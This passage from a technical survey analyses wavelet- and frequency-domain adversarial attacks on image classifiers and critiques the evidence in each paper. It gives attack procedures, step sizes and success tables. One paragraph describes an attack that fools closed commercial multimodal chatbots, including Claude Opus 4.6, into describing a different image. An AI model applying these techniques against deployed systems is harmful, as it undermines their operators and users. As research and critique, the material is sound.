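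The $L_2$ version stays at its distortion limit by removing the perturbation from one square window and using the freed distortion in another. There it adds a pattern with a positive peak in one half and a negative peak in the other. This pattern resembles a Haar detail wavelet, except that the attacker can place it anywhere in the image instead of on a fixed grid. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the contrast between the halves reduced the number of queries needed. An attacker can therefore use wavelet-like shapes without searching over wavelet coefficients.

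SimBA and Square Attack both keep a change only if it lowers the loss, a rule that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes as common in query-based attacks. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), Square Attack has a high success rate with a few dozen queries, while attacks that see only labels need thousands. Square Attack's low count depends on the distortion limit, because a looser limit makes the search easier. SimBA's average of 1,665 queries comes from a search that builds up distortion from zero, so the two counts are comparable only if Square Attack's limit is close to the distortion at which SimBA succeeds.

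## Which wavelet subbands fool a classifier when gradients are available

An attacker with white-box access can compute how the loss changes with every wavelet coefficient, and can confine an attack to one subband to measure how often it still fools the classifier. Anshumaan et al. did this with WaveTransform on several datasets. Their results are the most direct evidence on which subbands matter, but their limit on pixel changes lets some of the perturbation spread into other subbands.

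### A sign step in the coefficients and a limit on the pixels

WaveTransform is an untargeted attack. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Add random noise of at most 8/255, or about 0.031, to each pixel value.
2. Split the image into the LL, LH, HL and HH subbands.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen subbands, and move each of their coefficients by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss.
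4. Invert the transform, then clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1 and to within 8/255 of the original.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2.

The attack takes up to 20 steps and restarts up to 20 times with fresh noise, so an image counts as correctly classified only if none of the 400 gradient steps fools the classifier.

The step of 0.05 is large for a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. As in the earlier Haar example, a sign step in all four subbands moves either one pixel of a 2 × 2 block by 0.1 or all four by 0.05. The allowed range is 0.063 wide, so a move of 0.1 always reaches the limit and a move of 0.05 usually does. After clipping, most of the pixels that moved differ from their original values by exactly 8/255. A pixel attack with sign steps produces much the same kind of perturbation, so WaveTransform on all subbands is closer to a pixel attack than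 its description suggests.

With a single Haar subband, clipping is mostly harmless. Each step moves every pixel by 0.025, and three steps in the same direction bring all four pixels of a block to the limit. This erases the initial random noise and leaves a perturbation only in the chosen subband.

Clipping causes more trouble when the attack changes LH, HL and HH together. One pixel of each block then moves by 0.075, and the other three move by 0.025 in the opposite direction. These changes add up to zero, so LL stays the same until clipping cuts the 0.075 to 0.031. If the block started without noise, about a sixth of the perturbation's energy is then in LL. If the steps continue in the same direction, one pixel ends at one limit and the other three at the opposite limit, and LL holds a quarter of the energy, as much as each of the other subbands.

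Clipping the perturbation changes the low-frequency LL subband, so an attack on "all high subbands" does not produce a purely high-frequency perturbation. The attack doesn't choose the sign of the LL change, so the change may not help fool the classifier. Scaling down the whole perturbation to fit the limit, instead of clipping it, would leave LL unchanged.

### Accuracy after attack, by subband

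Anshumaan et al. attacked ResNet-50 on three of the datasets in this table, and a small network of their own on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothes. Multi-PIE contains photographs of faces. The entries are the percentages of images that the network still classified correctly:

| Subbands attacked | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Multi-PIE | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
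| None | 94.38 | 87.88 | 99.41 | 75.29 |
| LL | 3.11 | 59.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| LH | 7.10 | 78.51 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| HL | 6.56 | 72.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| HH | 13.77 | 80.56 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03 | 70.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.16 | 58.36 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, perturbing any single subband fools the network on most images. LL is the most effective single subband and HH the least. The three high-frequency subbands together do better than LL, but they contain three times as many coefficients, so this doesn't show that high frequencies are more useful. Comparing single subbands is fairer because they have the same number of coefficients and, with the Haar wavelet, each can change pixels by the full amount allowed.

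On Fashion-MNIST, attacking LL causes almost all of the drop in accuracy. Attacking it alone leaves accuracy at 59.04%, and adding the other three subbands lowers this by less than a percentage point. Anshumaan et al. suggest that the attack does less damage here because the images have little texture or shape information and the network is shallow. Their experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

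The Multi-PIE and Tiny-ImageNet columns provide little information about frequency. The differences on Multi-PIE come from two to four of 3,557 test images. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 400 steps, perturbing almost any subband fools these networks on almost every image. Using a smaller limit, or measuring the smallest successful perturbation in each subband, would have distinguished the subbands better.

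Anshumaan et al. also tried the longer filters db2 and db3 and a biorthogonal wavelet, and found Haar the most effective throughout. On Fashion-MNIST, its advantage was at least 1.61 percentage points. This small difference applies to the filters as used in an attack with sign steps of 0.05. A longer filter spreads each coefficient over more pixels, so the same step and clipping produce a different perturbation.

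### Comparison with attacks on pixels

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack on pixels, repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient and clips the result to the perturbation limit after each step. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.06%, compared with 0.16% for WaveTransform on all subbands. On ImageNet, where the clean accuracy was 76.13%, PGD lowered it to 0.01% and WaveTransform to 0.05%. WaveTransform surpassed only the one-step fast gradient sign method, which left accuracies of 46.27% on CIFAR-10 and 8.2% on ImageNet. Anshumaan et al. conclude more broadly that their attack surpasses existing attacks or performs comparably.

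WaveTransform and PGD differ by about ten fooled images on CIFAR-10 and twenty on ImageNet, so neither has a meaningful advantage in success. WaveTransform shows no sign of lower distortion either. Anshumaan et al. gave PGD a limit of 0.03, nearly the same as their own 8/255, and both attacks averaged above 99 on an image quality scale where the unchanged image scores 100. The paper does not report $L_2$ distortion, which could still differ because WaveTransform stops at the first wrong label.

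They also compared WaveTransform with a 2020 steganographic attack by Ud Din and colleagues, which hides a "secret" image in the wavelet coefficients of the image being attacked. The attacker tries several candidate secret images and keeps the one that fools the target classifier most often. With the best secret image, this attack achieved a fooling ratio (the share of all images whose predicted label changes) of 84.77% on ResNet-50, compared with 99.95% for WaveTransform.

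The two attacks use different resources, since WaveTransform computes new gradients for every image and the steganographic attack only selects a secret image. The 99.95% figure also seems to be 100% minus the remaining accuracy of 0.05%. If so, it counts as fooled every image the network had already misclassified, whether or not the attack changed its label.

### Changing only the detail coefficients

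Santamaria-Pang and colleagues instead trained a generator, WGAP, to produce the perturbation in a single pass. WGAP takes an image's detail coefficients at one level of the transform and returns altered ones. It is trained to push Inception-v3 towards the label with the lowest predicted probability for the image, with a penalty when the change exceeds a distortion budget. Once trained, it can attack a new image without gradients or queries.

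They trained separate generators for three levels and three budgets, and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they trained GAP, an existing generator of pixel perturbations, with the same kind of budget. These are the fooling ratios at the smallest budget, 0.05, with the share of coefficients that each generator can change in an orthonormal transform:

| Generator changes | Share of coefficients | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
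|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (GAP) | 100% | 84.4% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| Level 1 details (finest) | 75% | 91.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Level 2 details | 19% | 81.1% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| Level 3 details | 5% | 34.2% | 84.4% | 88.7% |

Changing the finest details worked best, but a generator for level 1 can change sixteen times as many coefficients as one for level 3. The coarser levels look more useful per coefficient. Level 2 has a quarter as many coefficients as level 1 and works almost as well against the two networks that weren't used to train the generator. No generator changed the approximation coefficients, so the experiment can't show whether changing low frequencies would work better.

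At the largest budget, 0.25, the choice of domain makes little difference on the unseen networks. Perturbing pixels reaches 98.6% and 99.6%, and perturbing level 1 details reaches 99.8% and 99.7%.

Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal distortion, because the budget is enforced only through a penalty, so the generator can exceed it or leave some of it unused. At budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues measured $L_2$ distortions of 4.2% to 5.4% for WGAP, compared with 3.3% for the original GAP. P-RGF, a query-based attack they also tested, needed only 1.4%. WGAP is fast and has a high fooling ratio, but it doesn't reduce distortion.

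Its perturbations survived defences better than GAP's. After JPEG compression, the level 1 generator still had a fooling ratio of 79.2% at the smallest budget, while the matching pixel generator's fell to 10.7%. The best level depended on the defence. Level 1 was more effective than level 2 against JPEG, but against ComDefend, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, level 2 reached 77.5% and level 1 reached 65.3%. Raising the budget to 0.1 lowered these ratios to 69.5% and 62.1%.

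### The frequencies of gradient-based perturbations

Researchers have long disagreed about which frequencies adversarial perturbations exploit. Zhang and colleagues' survey of the debate cites several studies that trace the weakness of networks to high frequencies. But Guo, Frank and Weinberger in 2018 and Sharma and colleagues in 2019, both discussed earlier, fooled networks with only low cosine frequencies. Maiya and colleagues argued in 2021 that adversarial examples are neither high- nor low-frequency, and that their frequencies depend on the dataset.

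Zhang and colleagues concluded that strong perturbations lie in "the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands". They based this on the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial coefficients, which had also guided their choice of bands. They measured it for PGD and the fast gradient sign method on several networks and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each round of the wavelet-packet transform splits every band into a coarse half, *a*, and a fine half, *d*, so three rounds give eight bands with three-letter labels. The similarity was lowest in *daa*, which they interpret as the fine half of the coarse band *aa*.

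This interpretation is probably a misreading of the labels. In *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method*, a journal version of the study, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state that they used PyWavelets. In that library, the first letter of a label stands for the first split, so *daa* belongs to the fine band *d*. The published numbers fit this order. A band's similarity should normally lie between those of its two halves. The similarity of *da* is 0.676, and its halves in PyWavelets' order are *daa* (0.647) and *dad* (0.692). In Zhang and colleagues' order, the halves would be *ada* (0.899) and *dda* (0.851), both much too high.

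The letters also don't sort the bands by frequency directly. Keeping every second sample after a fine filter reverses the order of the frequencies, so the coarse half of a fine band contains its higher frequencies. Taking this into account, the average similarities in order of frequency are:

| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.971 |
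| add | 0.939 |
| ada | 0.899 |
| dda | 0.851 |
| ddd | 0.770 |
| dad | 0.692 |
| daa | 0.647 |

The similarity falls steadily as the frequency rises, and there is no special concentration in the fine parts of coarse bands.

The fall does not show that the perturbations are mainly high-frequency either, because the measure also depends on how much of the image's energy each band holds. A perturbation perpendicular to the image's coefficients and equally strong in all eight bands would give 0.9996 in the lowest band and 0.647 in the highest if the image's content were about 40 times larger in the lowest. Photographs have much more energy at low frequencies, so even random noise would produce a similar ranking.

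The bands also differ from those of an ordinary image transform. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues flattened each image row by row into one long signal and joined the colour channels end to end. In this signal, a pattern of alternating black and white rows changes only once per row. On a 32 × 32 image, most of the pattern's energy falls in the lowest of the eight bands, although a two-dimensional transform would treat it as fine detail. The band labels therefore mainly describe how fast brightness changes along the rows.

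The results of Zhang and colleagues' query-based attack are more informative. On CIFAR-10, they varied the bands that it searches:

| Bands searched | Success | Mean $L_2$ | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 95.5% | 1.79 | 182 |
| daa | 63.7% | 2.20 | 263 |
| dad | 82.2% | 1.94 | 219 |
| aaa and dad | 98.7% | 2.27 | 216 |
| All three | 99.5% | 2.35 | 235 |

Of the three bands, the lowest had the highest success rate, the least distortion and the fewest queries. The band with the lowest similarity, *daa*, was the worst one to search. If the attack also uses PyWavelets' labels, it combines the lowest band with the two highest, and the pattern resembles WaveTransform's on CIFAR-10, where LL was the best single subband and adding detail subbands helped further.

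Zhang and colleagues compared the wavelet-packet attack with the cosine version of SimBA on ResNet-50, using ImageNet. The wavelet-packet attack averaged 426 queries and an $L_2$ distortion of 12.85. SimBA averaged 560 queries and a distortion of 4.65, with a success rate less than one percentage point lower. Part of the difference probably comes from step size, since the wavelet-packet attack changes 15 coefficients at a time.

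### Perturbations that transfer between networks

Frequency may matter more when the attacker has gradients for one network but wants to fool another. In tests by Anshumaan et al. on CIFAR-10, adversarial images made using ResNet-50 lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy from 94.76% to 46.94%, and those made using DenseNet-121 lowered ResNet-50's from 94.38% to 51.36%. The caption of their graph mislabels the drops, 47.82 and 43.02 points, as the remaining accuracies. They report that changes to low frequencies transferred better than changes to high ones, and that attacks on all subbands transferred best.

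Anshumaan et al. give no transfer results for PGD, so these results don't show that wavelets improve transfer. Their attack stops as soon as it fools the first network, so many of its images are probably close to that network's decision boundary. An attack designed for transfer would continue past that point.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) argue for low-frequency perturbations on the grounds that pixel gradients exploit fine patterns peculiar to one architecture, and that resizing or cropping an image easily destroys these patterns. Their attack searches the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that encodes an image into a small grid of numbers and decodes the grid back into an image. Small changes to the grid produce smooth changes in the image. A Fourier analysis of 100 perturbations showed that their energy was much more concentrated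 at low frequencies than in the pixel attacks.

With gradients from ResNet-50, the low-frequency attack fooled four vision transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best rival. Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and differ considerably from convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. On the five convolutional networks tested, including ResNet-50 itself, a rival pixel attack did slightly better, averaging 95.6% compared with 92.7% for the low-frequency attack. With ResNet-50 gradients, the low-frequency attack therefore had an advantage only when transferring between dissimilar architectures.

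However, the distortion in this comparison is probably not equal. The nominal limit is 16/255, or 0.063, but the attack penalises larger changes without preventing them. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.077, above the limit. This gives the attack an unfair advantage over any rival that clips its pixel changes to 16/255.

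One of their ablations has a similar problem. When they regularly smoothed the changes to the compressed representation, the average success rate fell from 96.8% to 82.0%. But the smoothing also shrank the root-mean-square change by about 30%, so the drop isn't clear evidence against the low-frequency account. A test of frequency alone would have to smooth the perturbation and then rescale it to its original size.

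*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the other end of the frequency spectrum. Before computing each gradient, the attack adds noise to the image and randomly strengthens or weakens its Fourier components. It then blurs the gradient to several scales and combines the results, giving the coarsest version about 2.4 times the weight of the original. Finally, it takes a sign step along the combined gradient.

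With gradients from Inception-v3, the attack fooled eight defended models 68.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.5% for BSR, the best earlier method in the test. The abstract reports this 23.6-point gain. For the other three source networks, the gains were 16.2, 12.0 and 2.8 points.

The experiment's design only weakly supports Zheng and colleagues' view that this shows the critical role of high frequencies. Their high-frequency noise helps the attacker find a gradient that works for many versions of the image, but the perturbation itself comes from a smoothed gradient and doesn't include the noise. The printed formula also multiplies the noise, before the Fourier transform, by a weight that grows from one corner of the image to the opposite one. If the code follows the formula, the noise is stronger in one corner but equally strong at all frequencies. Each component improved transfer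 on its own, and the combination worked best, but showing that high frequencies were responsible would require a control with low-frequency noise.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attack chatbots that can describe images, aiming to make them describe a different picture. The attacker has gradients only for three public image encoders. At each step, the attack writes the pixel gradient as a sum of cosines and multiplies each coefficient by $(1-d)^p$, where $d$ runs from 0 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest. This keeps the coarse part of the gradient and suppresses the fine part, which Yuan and colleagues regard as specific to the encoders.

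The high-frequency part of the method applies to the encoders' internal features. An encoder divides the image into patches and computes a list of features for each. Yuan and colleagues transform these features along the sequence of patches and match only the components that vary quickly from patch to patch. With patches 16 pixels wide, the fastest alternation between neighbours repeats every 32 pixels, which is slow compared with a two-pixel Haar wave, although the features of a single patch can still describe fine texture. The attack had a higher success rate than the previous best method on all the closed commercial models tested, by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6.

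All three attacks smooth the perturbation or the pixel gradient, including the two that emphasize high frequencies. More evidence currently supports the low-frequency account of transfer between dissimilar networks. But none of the three comparisons varies only the perturbation's frequency while keeping its size fixed, and all use a nominal limit of 16/255, twice that of WaveTransform.

### Why the useful band varies

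Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "low frequency". In WaveTransform, the LL subband holds a quarter of the coefficients and includes everything that Santamaria-Pang and colleagues treat as level 2 and level 3 detail, apart from differences between the filters. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack used only one coefficient in 64. Image size also matters, because the LL subband of a CIFAR-10 image has only 16 × 16 values, while that of a 224 × 224 photograph has 112 × 112 and still shows plenty of texture.

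The rest depends on the classifier and the distortion limit, and a linear classifier shows how. Suppose an attacker may change only one Haar subband, $K$, and no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker can change each coefficient in that subband by up to $2\epsilon$, because this moves the four pixels of a block by $\epsilon$ each. Let $v_K$ be the part of the gradient in the subband. The attack can then lower the margin by at most

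$$2\epsilon\,\|v_K\|_1,$$

and it succeeds on images whose margin is smaller than that. (This ignores the limits at pure black and white.)

Take an invented classifier for which $\|v_K\|_1$ is 60 in LL and 20 in HH:

| Pixel limit | Largest margin LL can overcome | Largest margin HH can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 8/255 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 16/255 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

For an image with a margin of 2, neither subband works at the smallest limit, only LL works at the middle one, and both work at the largest. Depending on the limit, a researcher testing the same classifier could conclude that frequency doesn't matter, that low frequencies are essential, or that any subband will do. The near-zero accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet and Multi-PIE resemble the outcome at the largest limit, and the results on Fashion-MNIST resemble the outcome at the middle one.

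Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' experiment with swapped frequencies showed that the values of $\|v_K\|_1$ depend on what the network has learned. They also found that sensitivity was more even in CIFAR-10 networks, which is consistent with WaveTransform's success on CIFAR-10 with every individual subband. Architecture matters too, since Shaar and colleagues' smooth perturbations had their clearest advantage on transformers when the gradients came from ResNet-50.

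An attacker with white-box access doesn't need to choose subbands in advance. The gradient shows how much each subband can contribute for a given image, and an attack that leaves all of them free can use whichever ones matter. Choosing a subband beforehand is more useful when the gradient comes from a different network, because some of the gradient's directions may not work on the target.

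## Making the change hard to see: texture, detail and perceptual measures

Two perturbations can have the same $L_2$ size, yet one can be much easier to see than the other. A faint grain stands out against a clear sky but disappears on gravel, because gravel already varies by more than the grain adds. This effect, known as texture masking, gives attackers a reason to use wavelets even though an orthonormal transform leaves the minimum $L_2$ distortion unchanged.

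Masking works best when the texture and the perturbation have a similar scale. Gravel, for example, hides fine grain but not a broad shadow. An attacker using masking therefore has to control both where a change goes and how coarse it is. The attacker can control both by choosing which wavelet coefficients to change, whereas a single pixel has no adjustable scale and a cosine that spans the whole image has no position. A large detail coefficient in the original image also marks an existing edge or texture at that scale, so the attacker can use these coefficients to choose where to hide a change. Wavelets are convenient for masking but not necessary, since a pixel attack could do something similar by allowing larger changes where neighbouring pixels vary more.

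### Scores for visibility

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and correlation of two images within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network and adds up the differences between their internal features, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity.

SSIM has masking built into its formula. Suppose the attacker adds noise of variance $v$ to a window whose own variance is $\sigma^2$, without changing the mean, and the noise is uncorrelated with the image. The SSIM of that window is then

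$$\frac{2\sigma^2+C}{2\sigma^2+v+C},$$

where $C$ is usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise with a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 0.03 lowers the score of a perfectly flat window to 0.50. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same noise lowers it only to 0.96. An attack that hides its changes in texture will therefore get a good SSIM score even if people notice the changes, for example because the noise is much finer or coarser than the texture.

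LPIPS has a different weakness. Adversarial perturbations change the internal features of neural networks, so an invisible perturbation could raise the LPIPS score if it transfers to the network LPIPS uses.

### Keeping the coarse picture fixed

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, penalise changes to the low-frequency part of the image. They apply one level of the Haar transform, discard the three detail subbands and invert the transform. The result, $\phi(x)$, is the image with each 2 × 2 block replaced by its average. For an original $x$ and a changed image $x'$, the penalty is

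$$\lambda\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1.$$

Raising all four pixels of a block by 0.1 adds a penalty of $0.4\lambda$. There is no penalty for raising one diagonal by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1, because the block's average stays the same.

The rest of the attack acts on the network's internal features instead of its label scores. It makes the changed image's features less similar to the original's and more similar to those of the image in the same batch that least resembles the original. Luo and colleagues call the attack SSA when it omits the wavelet penalty and SSAH when it includes it.

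Luo and colleagues motivate the penalty by masking, since people notice changes in smooth regions more than changes near edges or in texture. But the penalty controls only the scale of a change, so the diagonal pattern above incurs no penalty in a clear sky or on gravel. In their examples, SSAH's perturbations do gather near edges and textures, probably because the network is sensitive to fine detail there.

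These are their results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. PerC-AL is an attack that minimises a measure of perceived colour difference, and lower values are better in every column except success:

| Attack | Success | $L_2$ as printed | Low-frequency change | Colour difference | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.67 | 152.51 | 12.14 |
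| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 1.59 | 90.62 | 11.56 |
| SSA | 98.56% | 2.34 | 1.05 | not given | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.06 | 124.32 | 3.90 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack has the lowest $L_2$, PerC-AL the lowest colour difference and SSAH the lowest low-frequency change. Each does best on the measure it was designed to minimise, so we can't tell from these three columns which perturbation is hardest to see.

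The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is more independent. It compares the statistics of Inception-v3 features for the original and perturbed images. Luo and colleagues consider it consistent with human judgement, but they did not ask people to compare the images. FID has the same weakness as LPIPS, because a perturbation that partly transfers from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 can raise it without being visible.

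Even if we accept FID, wavelets explain little of the improvement. FID falls from 12.14 for Carlini-Wagner to 4.63 for SSA, which has no wavelet penalty, and then to 3.90 for SSAH. About 91% of the drop comes from other differences between the attacks. One is that Luo and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa=40$, a high setting that increases the distortion. The rest of the drop may also come from the perturbation's size, because SSA has no size penalty and adding the wavelet penalty made the perturbations smaller as well as finer. Testing SSA with an ordinary $L_2$ penalty would have separated the two effects.

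The distances in the table are probably squared. Luo and colleagues also ran PGD with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. On a 224 × 224 colour image, this limit allows an $L_2$ distance of at most 12.2, but they report 54.97 for PGD and 17.41 for the low-frequency part of its change. Both figures are possible if they are squared distances, since the squared distance can reach 148. The true $L_2$ distances would then be about 1.35 for SSAH and 1.23 for Carlini-Wagner.

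The ratio of the two columns, once squared, is the share of the perturbation's energy in the LL subband, which is about 44% for Carlini-Wagner, 45% for SSA and 3% for SSAH. LL has only a quarter of the coefficients, so the two attacks without the wavelet penalty put more energy there than an even spread would. By mostly avoiding LL, SSAH gives up directions that are useful for fooling the network. This lowered the success rate only slightly on ImageNet, but a strong penalty can lower it more. With a weaker version of the attack loss, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 61%.

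### Removing detail instead of adding noise

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fools classifiers by removing information from the image. It divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, and quantises the coefficients. Quantising means dividing a coefficient by a step size, rounding to a whole number and multiplying by the step size again. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 23 becomes 20 and a coefficient of 3 becomes 0. JPEG compression does the same to save space, but AdvDrop sets the step sizes to raise the classifier's loss.

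AdvDrop's rounding ties the change to the content of the image. A coefficient of zero stays at zero for any step size, so AdvDrop cannot add texture to a flat block. But rounding can increase contrast, as when a coefficient of 27 becomes 30.

The blocks themselves can become visible. Suppose two neighbouring blocks have average brightnesses of 104 and 106 on a scale from 0 to 255, and rounding moves them to 100 and 110. The difference between them grows from 2, which is barely visible, to 10, which appears as a seam.

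*A Method for Adversarial Example Generation Using Wavelet Transformation* (Takahashi, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) replaces the blocks with a three-level Daubechies wavelet transform of the whole image to avoid such seams. It also drops the quantisation. The attack multiplies each detail coefficient by its own factor, which starts at 1, and uses the gradient to decide which factors to lower. It never raises a factor, and it leaves the approximation coefficients unchanged.

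A factor of 0.9 reduces a coefficient of 20 to 18 and a coefficient of 0.1 to 0.09. If the factors stay between 0 and 1, no coefficient can change by more than its own size. The attack therefore makes its larger changes where the image already has strong detail, which suits masking better than SSAH's penalty does. Kalmykov and colleagues' logarithmic rule does the opposite. However, lowering the factors too far would visibly blur edges.

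Takahashi and colleagues made adversarial versions of 2,500 ImageNet photographs using the network VGG19 and tested them on a related network, VGG11. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for smaller perturbations. The table shows the lowest and highest of their five learning rates, with PSNR converted to an approximate RMS change:

| Attack | Errors by VGG11 | Mean PSNR | RMS change, out of 255 |
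|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 18.68% | 32.43 dB | 6.1 |
| Wavelet factors, lowest rate | 21.64% | 43.16 dB | 1.8 |
| Wavelet factors, highest rate | 27.80% | 37.30 dB | 3.5 |

The wavelet attack did better than AdvDrop on both measures at every learning rate. But the abstract's two main figures, a PSNR of about 43 and a 9-point increase in errors, come from different runs. The run with a PSNR of about 43 increased errors by only 3 points.

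Takahashi and colleagues do not report how often VGG11 misclassified the original photographs. They chose photographs that VGG19 classified correctly, but VGG11 may have misclassified some of them without any attack. If it had misclassified 15%, for instance, AdvDrop would have raised that rate by less than 4 percentage points and the wavelet attack by about 7 to 13.

The wavelet paper's AdvDrop results also come from only one setting, which allowed large changes. In tests by Luo and colleagues, AdvDrop fooled ResNet-50 on 99.76% of images with a printed $L_2$ of 14.95. If that figure is the squared norm, it corresponds to a PSNR of about 40 dB. The networks differ, but the chosen setting may partly explain AdvDrop's low PSNR in the wavelet paper.

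PSNR also can't test the argument for wavelets. It is a logarithmic form of the RMS change, so a seam along a block edge and diffuse grain with the same energy get the same score. The evidence about seams is a set of example pictures, in which AdvDrop's output has block lines and the wavelet attack's doesn't. This supports choosing a transform without blocks, but the pictures also differ in the size of the perturbation.

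### Training a generator with a wavelet penalty

*Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Wavelet Transform* (Bi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes Wavelet-AdvGAN, a trained generator like Santamaria-Pang and colleagues' WGAP. Its training combines a loss for fooling the target classifier with two terms meant to keep the changed image close to the original. One comes from a second network that learns to tell changed images from real ones. The other compares the wavelet subbands of the changed and original images, weighting LL at 0.4 and each detail subband at 0.2.

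For each subband, the wavelet term uses an approximate Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to turn one collection of values into another. As the paper defines it, this distance depends on the values of the coefficients but not on their positions. The distance between (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5) is essentially zero, although the $L_2$ distance is 7.07. The term thus discards the positions that make wavelets useful for masking, and an attacker could move texture from a wall to the sky without penalty.

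On CIFAR-10 networks trained with data augmentation, Wavelet-AdvGAN had an average success rate of 96.2%, compared with 95.0% for AI-GAN and 94.3% for AdvGAN, two earlier generators. Its $L_2$ distortion was slightly higher, at 2.00 compared with 1.95 and 1.98. Bi and colleagues emphasise sparsity instead, because their attack changes 3,061 values per image, compared with 3,063 and 3,062 for the others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so all three attacks change more than 99% of them.

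The reported sizes are also inconsistent. With a largest change of 0.0079, an image of 3,072 values can have an $L_2$ distortion of at most 0.44, far below the reported 2.00, so the two figures cannot use the same pixel scale. Bi and colleagues give a perceptibility score of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for a baseline (lower is better), but do not explain who or what produced the scores. Removing the wavelet term lowered the success rate by 0.74 percentage points on average, but they do not report how it changed the distortion or the perceptibility score. Their experiments therefore give little reason to think the term makes perturbations harder to see.

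### A limit shaped by a redundant transform

In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) ask why frequency-based attacks work. They object that most such attacks add a transform and a frequency filter to PGD but still limit the perturbation in pixels. The limit is therefore unrelated to the transform, and the final perturbation doesn't solve any clearly stated problem involving frequencies. They propose building the transform into the limit.

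Their transform is a Gabor frame, a redundant family of waves. Each wave is an oscillation multiplied by a smooth window, which fades it out on both sides. Unlike wavelets, which get shorter as their frequency rises, all the waves in a Gabor frame have windows of the same width. Write $\Psi$ for the matrix that computes the coefficients of a perturbation $\delta$. The attacker then solves

$$\max_\delta\;\ell(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^\top M\delta\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad M=\Psi^*D\,\Psi,$$

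where $\ell$ is here the classification loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and $\Psi^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $\Psi$. The diagonal matrix $D$ gives each coefficient a weight. It is lower for waves with a large summed overlap with the rest of the frame, so that redundant waves don't dominate the limit. Because the limit applies to the coefficients of $\delta$ itself, the attacker also avoids the ambiguity of redundant transforms.

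The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid that is long in directions where $M$ is small and short where it is large. At each step, the attack moves along $M^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient, so it goes further in directions that count less toward the limit. If the resulting perturbation $\delta$ is outside the ellipsoid, the attack moves it to the nearest allowed point. Kouni and colleagues prove that this point is $(I+2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta$ (using the real part of $M$) and find $\lambda$ by bisection.

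With an orthonormal transform and equal weights, $M$ would be a multiple of the identity and the ellipsoid would be a ball, so the attack would be ordinary PGD with an $L_2$ limit. Any advantage of the Gabor frame must therefore come from how it stretches the ball.

### Success rates and equal volumes

Kouni and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, against ordinary pretrained networks and defended ones from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers. The two baselines, both with an $L_\infty$ limit, were AutoAttack, a standard suite of pixel attacks for testing defences, and F-PGD, a version of PGD that uses the Fourier transform.

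When an attack had access to the target's gradients, the Gabor attack succeeded on nearly every image for ordinary networks, about as often as AutoAttack. The larger differences appeared in transfers to other networks, with these average success rates:

| Attack and limit | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor, smaller limit | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
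| Gabor, doubled limit | 75.4% | 63.5% | 96.9% | 83.8% |
| AutoAttack, smaller limit | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| AutoAttack, doubled limit | 44.0% | 41.6% | 89.6% | 64.9% |
| F-PGD, smaller limit | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
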